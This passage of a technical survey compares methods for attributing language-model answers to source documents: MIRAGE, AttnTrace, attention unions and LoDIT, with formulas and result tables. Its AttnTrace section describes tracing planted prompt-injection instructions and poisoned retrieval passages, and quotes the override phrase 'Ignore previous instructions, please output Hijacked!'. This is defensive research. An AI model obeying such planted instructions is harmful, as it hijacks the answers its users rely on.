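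### The highest-scoring position and the responsible word

Even when pooling selects one token, that token may not be the word responsible for the score. Sadeghi and Becker describe the vector at a position as the token's own starting vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward steps have added to it. With $e_t$ for the starting vector, and $A_{l,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ for what those two steps add in layer $l$, the score is

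$$z_t = b + w \cdot e_t + \sum_l w \cdot \left(A_{l,t} + F_{l,t}\right)$$

Only $w \cdot e_t$ depends on the token alone. The other terms also depend on earlier tokens that attention has mixed in, so a probe can give "doors" a high score because of an earlier word.

Sadeghi and Becker cut reviews off after 120 words and scored only the final token. This still separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of 0.968 to 0.983. The last word of such an excerpt is often unrelated to the writer's opinion, so its vector must carry information from earlier in the review.

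McKenzie and colleagues give an example in which one word was clearly responsible. Their probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. When they removed "emergency", the verdict changed. They used attention weighting, but made-up scores for a probe with max pooling show why such a word need not have the highest score:

| Text | via | emergency | exit | doors | Maximum |
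|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Without "doors" | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | | 2.1 |
| Without "emergency" | 0.2 | | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm still goes off if the top-scoring word, "doors", is deleted, but not if "emergency" is deleted. Highlighting "doors" would correctly show where the maximum occurred but would mislead someone looking for its cause.

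In a one-layer convolutional classifier, the score at each position depends only on the words in the filter's window. The three-word filter that gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42 would give that phrase the same score in any review. In a transformer, the score at position 5,000 can depend on all 5,000 tokens up to that point. The scores in the 16-token windows used by He and colleagues can therefore depend on anything earlier in the conversation, as well as on the tokens in the window.

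This also weakens the guarantee that max pooling provides about discarded phrases. In a transformer, the maximum discards the score at "emergency", but the word still affects the result through the vector at "doors". The guarantee still holds for text after the winning position if the model's attention reaches only earlier positions. Those later tokens cannot affect the winning score, so removing them leaves the maximum unchanged. To find out which earlier words mattered, one has to edit the text and rerun the language model, because rerunning the probe on the stored vectors would leave the influence of "emergency" in place.

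## Turning token scores into a list of cited documents

A probe for harmful requests needs one verdict, so it can pool a single list of token scores. Citing documents requires a table of contribution scores, because each token of an answer may draw on different parts of different documents. Suppose someone asks what the capital of Germany is and since when, and a model given three documents answers "Berlin, since 1990". Here are made-up scores for the two informative answer tokens, with each document token preceded by its document's number:

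| Answer token | 1: capital | 1: is | 1: Berlin | 2: reunified | 2: in | 2: 1990 | 3: Berlin | 3: clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1990 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that turns this table into citations has to combine the scores within each document, combine them over the answer, and select the documents to cite. Averaging all of a document's scores gives 1.83 for document 1, 2.17 for document 2 and 1.5 for document 3, so a cutoff of 2 leaves only document 2. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring document token for each answer token cites documents 1 and 2. A rule that keeps the top two also cites document 3, which is about nightlife, because of the word "Berlin".

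### Finding the answer tokens that depend on the documents

MIRAGE, the method that Qi and colleagues proposed, begins by working out which answer tokens the documents affected. It runs the model over the finished answer twice, with the documents in the prompt and without them, and keeps the preceding answer tokens the same. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ at position $i$ with the documents and $Q_i(v)$ is its probability without them, the shift at that position is

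$$m_i = \sum_v P_i(v) \log \frac{P_i(v)}{Q_i(v)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the documents make no difference. If they raise the probability of "Berlin" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lower that of "Bonn" from 0.5 to 0.1, it is 0.37. This step in effect tests the result of removing all the documents at once.

A token counts as context-sensitive if its shift is at least the mean plus one standard deviation of the shifts in the answer. With shifts of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0, the threshold is 1.25 and only the last token passes. This rule needs no labelled data, but its threshold is relative to the shifts in the same answer. If every shift were a hundred times smaller, the last token would still pass with 0.02, although the documents had barely affected the answer. An answer that the model wrote from memory can therefore still get a citation.

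The opposite error can also happen. With shifts of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.38, so no token passes even though the documents strongly affected four of the five. This is probably uncommon, because most answers contain many function words whose probabilities barely shift. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which they chose to match human labels on 142 examples.

### From document tokens to citations

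For each context-sensitive token, MIRAGE looks up what the model would have written without the documents. Say that is "Bonn" instead of "Berlin". It then puts the documents back and computes how strongly each document token affects the gap between the two:

$$a_{ij} = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_j} \big( p(y_i) - p(y_i') \big) \right\rVert$$

Here $y_i$ is the token in the answer, $y_i'$ is the alternative, and $x_j$ is the starting vector of document token $j$. The score is the length of the gradient. A length has no sign, so a document token that favours "Bonn" can score as high as one that favours "Berlin".

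MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring document tokens or the top 5%. It cites a document for a sentence if any of that document's tokens survive for any context-sensitive token in the sentence:

$$\text{cited} = \bigcup_{i\,:\,m_i \ge m^*} \{\text{doc}(j) : a_{ij} \ge a_i^*\}$$

If an answer token passes the threshold $m^*$, this filter always selects at least one document token for it. A sentence therefore goes without a citation only if none of its tokens pass $m^*$. The computation takes two ordinary runs of the model plus one gradient for each context-sensitive token, which requires a lot of compute when documents are long.

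### Agreement with human annotators

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments of whether each document supported the answer, using questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. MIRAGE requires the run that produced the answer, but the dataset did not record the order of the documents, so they shuffled the documents up to 200 times until the model gave the recorded answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples. The researchers also compared the results with those of an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another.

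| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |
| Entailment model, texts translated into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, relative threshold, top 3 | 79.0% |
| MIRAGE, relative threshold, top 5% | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated threshold, top 3 | 84.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated threshold, top 5% | 86.7% |

These figures measure agreement with human judgments of whether a document supports an answer, so a perfect measure of causal influence would lose points whenever the model answered from memory and a document happened to support the answer. MIRAGE, using only its first step and one document at a time, reached 82.7% on the full test set with the relative threshold. Google's PaLM 2, trained on 250 labelled examples to judge support, reached 94.1%, even without access to the computation that produced the answers.

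Agreement stayed about the same for filters from 3% to 20%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to most document tokens scoring low and only a handful standing out. This explanation works best if the percentage refers to the range of scores. If it refers to the number of tokens, a 20% filter on 500 document tokens would keep 100 of them for every context-sensitive token, and the combined set would probably include tokens from almost every document.

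They also tested MIRAGE on longer answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Two open models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, wrote answers with citations, which the researchers then replaced with citations from MIRAGE. An entailment model judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence (recall) and whether each citation was needed (precision). For Zephyr, MIRAGE with the 5% filter raised recall from 24.3% to 46.5% and precision from 41.4% to 44.7%. For Llama 2, recall rose from 19.8% to 29.1%, but precision fell from 37.9% to 26.2%.

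Part of the gain in recall comes from citing more often. The models had left 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences without a citation. The evaluation gives such sentences zero for both measures, so it penalises a method for citing nothing even if the documents had no influence on the sentence.

### When one token adds a source

Under a union rule, a single token is enough to add a document to the citations. In one answer about overbooked flights, the model wrote "According to a report from Science ABC" and then gave figures from document 1. Documents 1 and 4 both had "Science ABC" in their titles, so MIRAGE cited both for the whole sentence, although document 4 contained none of the figures. In another answer, document 4 was cited because of the word "Document" alone. A proportion rule would drop a source that contributed to so few tokens.

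Qi and colleagues attribute these cases to the difference between logical support and actual use of the context. Document 4 may well have made the name "Science ABC" slightly more probable. But document 1 contained the same name, so removing document 4 would probably have changed little.

In a third case, which is harder to interpret, an answer stated that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, while document 3 described entering the code to stop a siren that had already gone off. The entailment model linked the sentence to document 3, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model that wrote the answer may have garbled document 3, in which case the document did influence the sentence and MIRAGE missed it. Testing the model with document 3 removed would help to determine whether this happened.

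### Averaging only the most attended tokens

Tests with planted documents avoid some of this ambiguity, because the experimenter knows which texts were meant to cause the answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing attacks in which someone hides an instruction in a model's context or adds false passages to the collection it retrieves from. After the model gives the answer the attacker wanted, the method ranks the texts in the context by their contribution to that answer.

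AttnTrace combines scores over the answer before combining them within a document. For each context token $j$, it averages the attention from all answer tokens, over every head and layer, to get a single number $\bar a_j$. The obvious next step is to average $\bar a_j$ over all the tokens in a text. AttnTrace instead averages over $R_d$, the $K$ most attended tokens of text $d$:

$$e_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \in R_d} \bar a_j$$

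The score averages only the $K$ tokens with the most attention, instead of all of them, because attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops. If a text has fewer than $K$ tokens, the score averages them all. For example, if a planted text has 100 tokens, five with attention of 100 units and the rest with 1, its plain average is 5.95, slightly below that of a harmless text in which every token has 6. With $K=5$, the planted text scores 100 and the harmless one still scores 6.

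Wang and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about a whole sentence at its full stop. If so, attention to the full stop could indicate that the model used the sentence, but a reader would learn nothing from seeing the full stop highlighted. This is less of a problem for AttnTrace because it ranks whole texts.

### Why attention spreads over similar texts

A planted text can also look unimportant because other texts have the same effect. Suppose the context contains both "Ignore previous instructions, please output Hijacked!" and a second instruction with the same aim. Either could produce the output alone, but attention weights add up to one, so the attention is split between them.

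The effect follows from the softmax. Let $\beta_j$ be the score of token $j$ before softmax, and suppose $m$ tokens favour the same output, with their scores at most $\Delta$ apart. The highest attention weight among them is $e^{\beta_{\max}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\beta_j}$ over the whole context. That sum includes the other $m-1$ tokens, each of which adds at least $e^{\beta_{\max}-\Delta}$. Dividing through gives

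$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

With ten equally strong tokens, none can get a weight above 0.1. If their scores differ by up to 2, the limit is 0.45, so similar texts dilute each other most. A lower limit doesn't prove that the actual weights fall, but Wang and colleagues found that the highest weight on any planted token fell steadily as they added planted texts and removed harmless ones to keep the length constant.

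To counter this, AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the texts, computes $e_d$ for each text drawn, and repeats the process 30 times. The final score of text $d$ is

$$\alpha_d = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[d \in C^{(b)}]\; e_d^{(b)}$$

where $B=30$, $C^{(b)}$ is the $b$-th sample, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the sample contains the text and 0 otherwise. If five texts compete, a sample contains two of them on average, so each gets more attention. Because the formula divides by 30 and not by the number of times the text appeared, luck also plays a part. A text that appears in 15 samples scores 25% more than an equally influential one that appears in the expected 12.

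Although this procedure removes texts, it isn't a removal test, because it measures attention and not the answer's probability.

### Tracing planted texts

In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in long contexts and split the contexts into 100-word texts. In another, they included five false passages among the 50 retrieved for each question. Each method had to select five texts. Precision is the share of selected texts that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious texts that the method selected. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two question-answering datasets.

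| Method | Instructions in MuSiQue: precision | Recall | Seconds | False passages in HotpotQA: precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention average | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AttnTrace, $K=5$ | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Remove one text at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Give the model one text at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
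| TracLLM (searches over sets of texts) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| RAGOrigin (scores texts independently) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 9.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4.1 |

Recall on MuSiQue reaches only 0.81 because an instruction can span two texts, which leaves more than five texts to find. Removing one text at a time works poorly because the model still gives the same answer from the remaining copies.

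RAGOrigin was as accurate as AttnTrace in these tests and took about half the time. But when the researchers split an instruction into four fragments that only work together, RAGOrigin's precision on MuSiQue fell to 0.33 and its recall to 0.37, while AttnTrace achieved 0.78 and 0.87. Attention to a fragment can be high even if the fragment could not have produced the answer alone.

Values of $K$ from 5 to 10 worked best, and accuracy declined gradually above that. The choice of $K$ matters more when the samples are small. With 10% of the texts in each sample, $K=5$ improved precision by 10% and recall by 7% over averaging all tokens. The full method's gain over the plain average is larger, so subsampling probably contributes more to that gain than the choice of $K$.

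Wang and colleagues also deleted the texts that AttnTrace flagged and ran the model again. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, with three false passages planted per question, the attack succeeded 49% of the time before the deletion and 4% afterwards, compared with 6% with no planted passages. This is good causal evidence about the flagged texts as a group. The researchers also tried to write malicious texts that would attract little attention, but they could not reduce attention to the level of harmless texts while keeping the attack effective. This supports using attention to trace attacks of this kind.

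### Keeping the evidence for each answer token separate

AttnTrace averages over the whole answer, so a document that matters for only one token can get a low score. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) keep the two prompt tokens that each answer token attends to most, and take the union of those that lie in documents. They use attention from one middle layer. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they treat attention to stray full stops as noise, and drop any document token that has no other selected token next to it. This suits their aim of showing readers a passage and not only ranking whole texts.

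Ding and colleagues also address a weakness of scores computed token by token. In the phrase "earned one million dollars in 2012", the model writes "one" before "million dollars" or the year, so its attention at that point may not identify the right passage. They use a grammatical parser to find the words that belong to the same fact and add the evidence for those words to the evidence for "one". On QuoteSum, a dataset with human-marked evidence, this raised accuracy with Llama 2 from 81.3% to 94.0%.

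They then ran a removal test with the passage each method had picked, using answer spans that depend on the documents according to MIRAGE's first step. These are the drops in log-probability for answers by Qwen2 7B on QuoteSum:

| Passage deleted | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 |
| Picked by the attention union | 4.08 |
| Picked by gradient scores, as in MIRAGE | 5.70 |
| Picked by comparing averaged vectors | 5.85 |
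| Picked by the attention union with related words | 6.17 |
| The one with the largest drop | 6.41 |

A drop of 6.17 divides the probability by about 480. Without the related words, the union did worse than both alternatives, so keeping tokens separate is not enough by itself. The test includes only spans that depend on the documents, so it measures how well a method picks the right passage, but not whether it would correctly cite nothing for a span the model wrote from memory. The plain attention union took 23 milliseconds per span, and the gradient method took 2,922.

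Attention from a different model worked just as well. When Llama 2 picked the passages for Qwen2's answers, the drop was 6.18. Wang and colleagues used Llama's attention to find the planted instructions behind answers by OpenAI's GPT-5, and recall was 0.92, against 0.93 for Llama's own answers. Llama's attention isn't a record of what happened inside GPT-5, so these results suggest that one can often find the influential text by matching it to the answer, especially when the answer repeats its words, as in Ding and colleagues' datasets. Matching may work less well when a model paraphrases or combines several sources.

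### Averaging over blocks of sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn token scores into sentence scores by averaging over blocks of the table. If $a$ is a sentence of the answer, $b$ a sentence of the prompt, and $s_{ij}$ the score linking answer token $i$ to prompt token $j$, then

$$S_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a|\,|b|} \sum_{i \in a} \sum_{j \in b} s_{ij}$$

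This rule gave document 1 a score of 1.83 in the Berlin example. It treats every cell equally, so a single strong link counts for less in a longer sentence. The same dilution led Wang and colleagues to average only the top $K$ tokens.

Their main concern is something that most citation rules leave out, the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Suppose the second sentence of an answer gets 0.2 of its influence directly from document 1, 0.1 from document 2, and 0.7 from the first sentence. If the first sentence got 0.1 from document 1 and 0.9 from document 2, the totals for the second sentence are

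$$\text{document 1: } 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27, \qquad \text{document 2: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$$

A rule that uses only direct influence would rank document 1 higher, but adding indirect influence reverses the order. Walker and Ewetz applied this correction to five kinds of scores. They deleted prompt sentences in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original answer fell. The correction improved the results in every comparison, by an average of 11% on a set of multi-step questions and lists of facts, and 16% on mathematics problems.

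Setting negative scores to zero and making the influences on each sentence add up to one keeps the calculation stable. But it also gives the prompt all of the credit for every sentence, even one the model could have written without it. The resulting scores can be used to rank sources, but not to decide whether any of them deserves a citation.

### Which rules can cite nothing

Whether a cutoff can leave the list empty depends on how the scores were scaled. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) presents a method for documents with text and images. The method selects attention heads that attend to the evidence but lose that attention when material from another document replaces the evidence. It averages their attention over each image and over sliding windows of text, then rescales the results so that the lowest score in a document is 0 and the highest is 1. It uses separate cutoffs for text and images,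 chosen to give the best balance of precision and recall on 90 labelled questions.

On 608 other questions, the method did better than asking the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to name its sources. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.485 to 0.596 for text and from 0.617 to 0.776 for images. The method was also about seven times faster. All the questions came from 20 documents, so the labelled and test questions probably shared documents, and the cutoffs may work less well on other documents.

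The rescaling gives the top item in every document a score of 1, so it passes any cutoff up to 1. If nothing passes, the method returns the highest-scoring item. Every test question had evidence in its document, so the experiment never penalised the method for always returning at least one item.

Unscaled attention might not solve the problem either. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) built an earlier method that reads citations from a single attention head. They found that such heads attended strongly to the answer in the document even when the model was answering from memory.

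The rules differ in how short a list they can return:

| Rule | What it cites | Can it cite nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | Every document with a surviving token | Yes, if no answer token passes the first threshold |
| AttnTrace | The $N$ highest-scoring texts | No, always $N$ |
| Attention union, for one span | The passage with the highest total score | No, always one |
| Attention union, for a sentence | Every passage with a surviving token | Yes, for example if all the most attended tokens are in the question |
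| Block average | Nothing until someone adds a cutoff | Depends on the cutoff |
| *MULTATTNATTRIB* | Every item above its cutoff | No, at least one |

Citing a fixed number of passages can force errors. Wang and colleagues planted three false passages per question and had AttnTrace name five, so precision could not exceed 0.6. Precision reached 0.59 and recall 0.99, which means the method found nearly all the false passages but also named at least two harmless ones each time. If nobody had planted any false passages, it would still have named five harmless ones.

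One remedy is to use the ranking only to narrow the search. Wang and colleagues passed the top three texts to DataSentinel, a separate program that detects planted instructions. DataSentinel had raised an alarm every time it checked a whole long context, even when there was no attack. With only the three texts, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, and it missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

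## Citing documents that contribute to a set share of the answer's tokens

MIRAGE and AttnTrace take their scores from gradients and attention, which any transformer provides. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) instead train the model to give every document a contribution score at each token it writes. Their method, LoDIT, then applies the proportion rule, citing a document for a statement if the document's score is above 3 on more than 75% of the statement's tokens.

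### A score for each document at each token

LoDIT labels each document in the prompt with one of ten tokens, from "AA" to "JJ". Each label is a single token in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 and rarely occurs in ordinary text. The program assigns the labels at random, so the model can't learn that "AA" is usually the best document. Albarede and colleagues tried three ways of placing them:

| Marking | Example |
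|---|---|
| Whole document | AA Berlin is the capital. It lies on the Spree. AA |
| Each sentence | AA Berlin is the capital. AA AA It lies on the Spree. AA |
| Each word | AA Berlin AA is AA the AA capital. AA It AA lies ... |

The labels are in the model's vocabulary, so each gets a logit whenever the model is about to write a token. Suppose the answer so far is "The capital of Germany is", and the logits are 20 for "Berlin", 4 for "AA" and 2 for "BB". The model writes "Berlin", and LoDIT records 4 and 2 as the contribution scores of the two documents at that token. With these logits, "AA" is about nine million times less probable than "Berlin" ($e^{16}$), so the labels practically never appear in the answer. The same run produces both the answer and the scores.

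The idea of reading labels this way comes from document ranking. In *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked a model which of several labelled documents was most relevant to a query, and ranked the documents by the logits of their labels. This takes one run of the model, whereas writing out a ranked list takes one run per token. They point out that these logits show a preference among the documents, but not how relevant each one is.

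Ranking requires only a preference among documents, but LoDIT compares each logit with a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is a problem for an untrained model because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit were 5 higher, the model would write the same answers with the same probabilities, but a document that had scored -1 would score 4 and pass the threshold. There is also no reason to expect a label after "The capital of Germany is", whereas the ranking prompt includes an explicit request for one. And language models tend to favour certain labels and positions regardless of what the documents contain.

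### Training the scores towards fixed targets

LoDIT deals with this by training the model on two tasks at once. One part of the loss is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next token of the answer. The other is the squared distance between each document's score and a target. If $c_{jk}$ is the score of document $k$ at token $j$ and $t_k$ is its target, the loss for one statement is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \sum_{j}\sum_{k} (c_{jk} - t_k)^2$$

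with $\alpha = 0.25$. There are four possible targets:

| What the label belongs to | Target |
|---|---|
| A document that the reference answer cites for this statement | 4 |
| Another document in the prompt | 2 |
| A document chosen at random | 0 |
| No document in the prompt | -2 |

The targets give the logits a fixed scale. The threshold of 3, which Albarede and colleagues settled on in early experiments, is halfway between the targets for cited and uncited documents, so a score must miss its target by at least 1 to end up on the wrong side.

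Two details of the published description can't be quite right. First, it describes the documents with a target of 0 as a random sample from the prompt, but every document in the prompt already has a target of 4 or 2. These are probably the unrelated documents that the researchers added whenever a question came with fewer than five documents. Second, the published formula sums only over the documents that the reference answer cites. That would make every target 4, so the sum above runs over all the labels.

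The training set has 20,312 examples from three collections of questions, documents and cited answers. In Trust-Align, GPT-4 wrote the answers by joining known correct claims to citations of documents that support them. Hagrid has answers written by a language model and annotated by humans, and ExpertQA has annotations by experts in many fields. The researchers deleted the written citations from the answers, so the model learns to cite only through its logits. In about a quarter of the examples, the documents don't contain the answer and the correct response is to refuse.

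A document gets the target 4 because the reference answer cites it. The scores are therefore trained to predict which documents support a statement, although Albarede and colleagues describe them as capturing an explicit causal influence.

### The proportion rule as a test of one ranked score

Let a statement have $n$ tokens, and write $\varphi$ for the threshold and $\lambda$ for the required share. The rule is

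$$\text{cited} = \Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c_{jk} > \varphi] > \lambda n\Big\}$$

The sum counts the tokens on which document $k$ passes.

Albarede and colleagues call this similar to top-k pooling and refer to the k-max pooling of Kalchbrenner and colleagues. They don't spell out the connection, but it takes only a few steps. Sort the scores of document $k$ from highest to lowest and call them $c_{(1)} \ge c_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge c_{(n)}$. The count of passing tokens is a whole number, so it is greater than $\lambda n$ exactly when it is at least $r = \lfloor \lambda n \rfloor + 1$, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. And at least $r$ scores pass exactly when the $r$-th highest score passes. LoDIT therefore cites document $k$ if and only if

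$$c_{(\lfloor \lambda n \rfloor + 1)} > \varphi$$

So the rule is equivalent to comparing one of the document's scores with the threshold. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, that score is the maximum. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an odd number of tokens, it is the median. The table below shows how the score's rank depends on the statement's length when $\lambda = 0.75$. The last column gives the probability of a citation in a made-up case where a document passes the threshold on each token independently with probability 0.9.

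| Tokens in the statement | Rank of the score that must pass | Tokens that may fail | Probability of a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.96 |

In statements of up to four tokens, every token has to pass, including any comma or full stop, so a single low score loses the citation. A five-token statement can have one low score and still keep it. Real scores at neighbouring tokens probably rise and fall together, which would make these jumps smaller.

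The formula requires a share of more than 75%, but the wording around it is "at least" the required percentage. If exactly 75% is enough, the rank would be $\lceil \lambda n \rceil$, and a four-token statement would need only three passing tokens instead of four.

That second version gives the same rank as dynamic k-max pooling in the first layer of a four-layer network, where the pooling keeps three quarters of the values, rounded up. For 18 words, the layer keeps 14 values, and the rank is 14 under both readings. For eight words, it keeps six, while the formula in LoDIT requires the seventh-highest score to pass. In both methods, the number of scores that matter grows with the length of the text, and a pattern that occurs only once has less effect than under max pooling.

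K-max pooling and the proportion rule are similar only in their choice of rank. K-max pooling passes $k$ numbers to the next layer in their original order, and the size of each one can affect the output. The proportion rule returns only yes or no, so the result stays the same if a passing score rises from 3.1 to 30 or if the scores are rearranged among the tokens. K-max pooling is also part of the network during training, so the training signal passes through the values it keeps. LoDIT compares all its scores directly with their targets and counts them only after the model has written the statement.

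The rule can still change what a user reads in one case, when it finds no document to cite and LoDIT replaces the answer with a refusal. The model writes the same tokens either way, but a higher threshold or a larger share can keep the user from seeing them.

### Four documents and eight tokens

This invented example has a statement of eight tokens, four documents, and a threshold of 3 for every rule. The proportion rule cites a document only if more than six tokens pass the threshold, so the document's seventh-highest token score determines whether it is cited.

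| Document | Scores | Tokens above 3 | 7th highest | Mean | Mean of the top 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 on all eight | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4.5 on one, 2 on seven | 1 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 4.5 |
| C | 3.1 on seven, 0 on one | 7 | 3.1 | 2.71 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| D | 4.5 on six, 1 on two | 6 | 1 | 3.63 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Cited** | | | A and C | A and D | A, C and D | all four |

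Every rule cites A, but only the maximum rule cites B. This resembles the case where MIRAGE cited an extra document because its title contained the words "Science ABC". The proportion rule is also robust to a single extreme value. If B's one high score were 45 instead of 4.5, its mean would rise to 7.38 and the mean rule would cite it, but its seventh-highest score would still be 2, so the proportion rule still wouldn't.

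C and D are the difficult cases. The proportion rule cites C, whose scores are barely above the threshold, but not D, whose scores are far above it on six of the eight tokens. If C's scores were only 0.2 lower, none would pass. If the rule accepted a share of exactly 75%, it would cite D as well. Given targets of 4 and 2, D looks like the stronger candidate, since scores of 4.5 are much more typical of a cited document than scores of 3.1. But if D's two low scores fall on the only tokens that state a fact, D probably shouldn't be cited. None of these rules account for this, because they treat all tokens alike.

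### Results on three sets of questions

Albarede and colleagues tested LoDIT with Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets, with five retrieved documents per question. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several short answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and ELI5 is the set of Reddit questions from the MIRAGE tests.

The scores they report come from Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, who also created the Trust-Align training data. The overall measure, TRUST, is the average of three parts:

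- **Answer correctness** is based on how many of the correct claims the answer includes, counting only the claims that the documents support. A model gets no credit for a correct claim that it remembered but that none of the documents contain.
- **Refusals** are scored by how well the model tells the questions it can answer from the documents apart from those it can't. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing.
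- **Citation groundedness** combines citation recall and precision, which an entailment model judges as in the MIRAGE tests.

Refusals matter a great deal because the documents don't contain answers to 338 of the 948 questions in ASQA, 705 of the 1,000 in QAMPARI and 793 of the 1,000 in ELI5. On ASQA, a model that always answers gets an F1 of 78.3 for answering and 0 for refusing, which average to a refusal score of 39.15.

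| System | ASQA: citations | TRUST | QAMPARI: citations | TRUST | ELI5: citations | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompted to cite | 60.85 | 61.66 | 21.50 | 28.81 | 43.77 | 42.06 |
| Llama 3.1 with MIRAGE | 52.92 | 59.01 | 23.70 | 29.54 | 39.47 | 41.63 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on Trust-Align data | 84.52 | 67.83 | 51.05 | 43.53 | 39.91 | 44.18 |
| LoDIT, whole documents marked | 82.69 | 70.86 | 41.91 | 47.63 | 53.28 | 48.94 |
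| LoDIT, sentences marked | 71.56 | 65.47 | 30.68 | 42.27 | 41.96 | 44.14 |
| LoDIT, words marked | 81.11 | 66.44 | 34.55 | 42.91 | 49.23 | 46.23 |
| Llama 3 with the full Trust-Align method | 88.26 | 69.23 | 58.77 | 54.95 | 50.24 | 44.87 |

With whole documents marked, LoDIT had a significantly higher TRUST score on all three sets than both MIRAGE and the same model trained on Trust-Align data. Much of its lead over the Trust-Align model has little to do with citations, because LoDIT's citations scored lower on ASQA and QAMPARI and higher only on ELI5. On QAMPARI, its citation score was 9 points lower, but its answer correctness more than made up for this, at 31.73 against 10.69. The 10.69 seems unusually low, since the older Llama 3 scored 33.85 after similar training. Albarede and colleagues suspect the change of model is responsible.

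The last row of the table is not in their comparison. The TRUST scores they list for Trust-Align with Llama 3 (66.45, 50.99 and 44.83) are those Song and colleagues give for a model that had only learned to imitate good answers. The full method adds a second stage, in which the model learns from pairs of good and bad answers to the same question. LoDIT scores 1.6 points higher than the full method on ASQA and 4.1 higher on ELI5 but 7.3 lower on QAMPARI, and its citations score higher only on ELI5.

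The large lead over MIRAGE is also hard to credit to the proportion rule. MIRAGE added citations to the answers of a model without special training, while LoDIT learned from more than 20,000 examples with reference citations. Both the scores and the rule for combining them differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the lead.

LoDIT took 0.23 to 0.40 seconds per question. It did best with five documents, the number usually used in training. Giving it four or six lowered its TRUST score by 0.6% to 5.3%. The order of the documents made little difference by the end of training. LoDIT has only ten labels, so it cannot mark more than ten documents.

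### The proportion rule against the maximum and the mean

Albarede and colleagues ran a better test of the rule by keeping the model and replacing only the last step. They tried a maximum rule, which cites a document if it contributes highly to at least one token, and a mean rule. They also tried the proportion rule on the original logits, without the training towards targets. The table gives TRUST scores.

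| Marking | Version | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Proportion rule | 70.86 | 47.60 | 48.94 |
| | Maximum | 67.76 | 47.27 | 46.65 |
| | Mean | 69.31 | 45.55 | 46.98 |
| | Original logits | 55.13 | 25.13 | 30.01 |
| Each sentence | Proportion rule | 65.73 | 39.39 | 42.54 |
| | Maximum | 60.17 | 37.53 | 37.97 |
| | Mean | 65.80 | 36.26 | 42.23 |
| | Original logits | 54.64 | 25.89 | 31.68 |
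| Each word | Proportion rule | 68.05 | 43.34 | 47.13 |
| | Maximum | 55.01 | 42.85 | 43.46 |
| | Mean | 66.07 | 40.94 | 47.98 |
| | Original logits | 56.74 | 26.17 | 33.05 |

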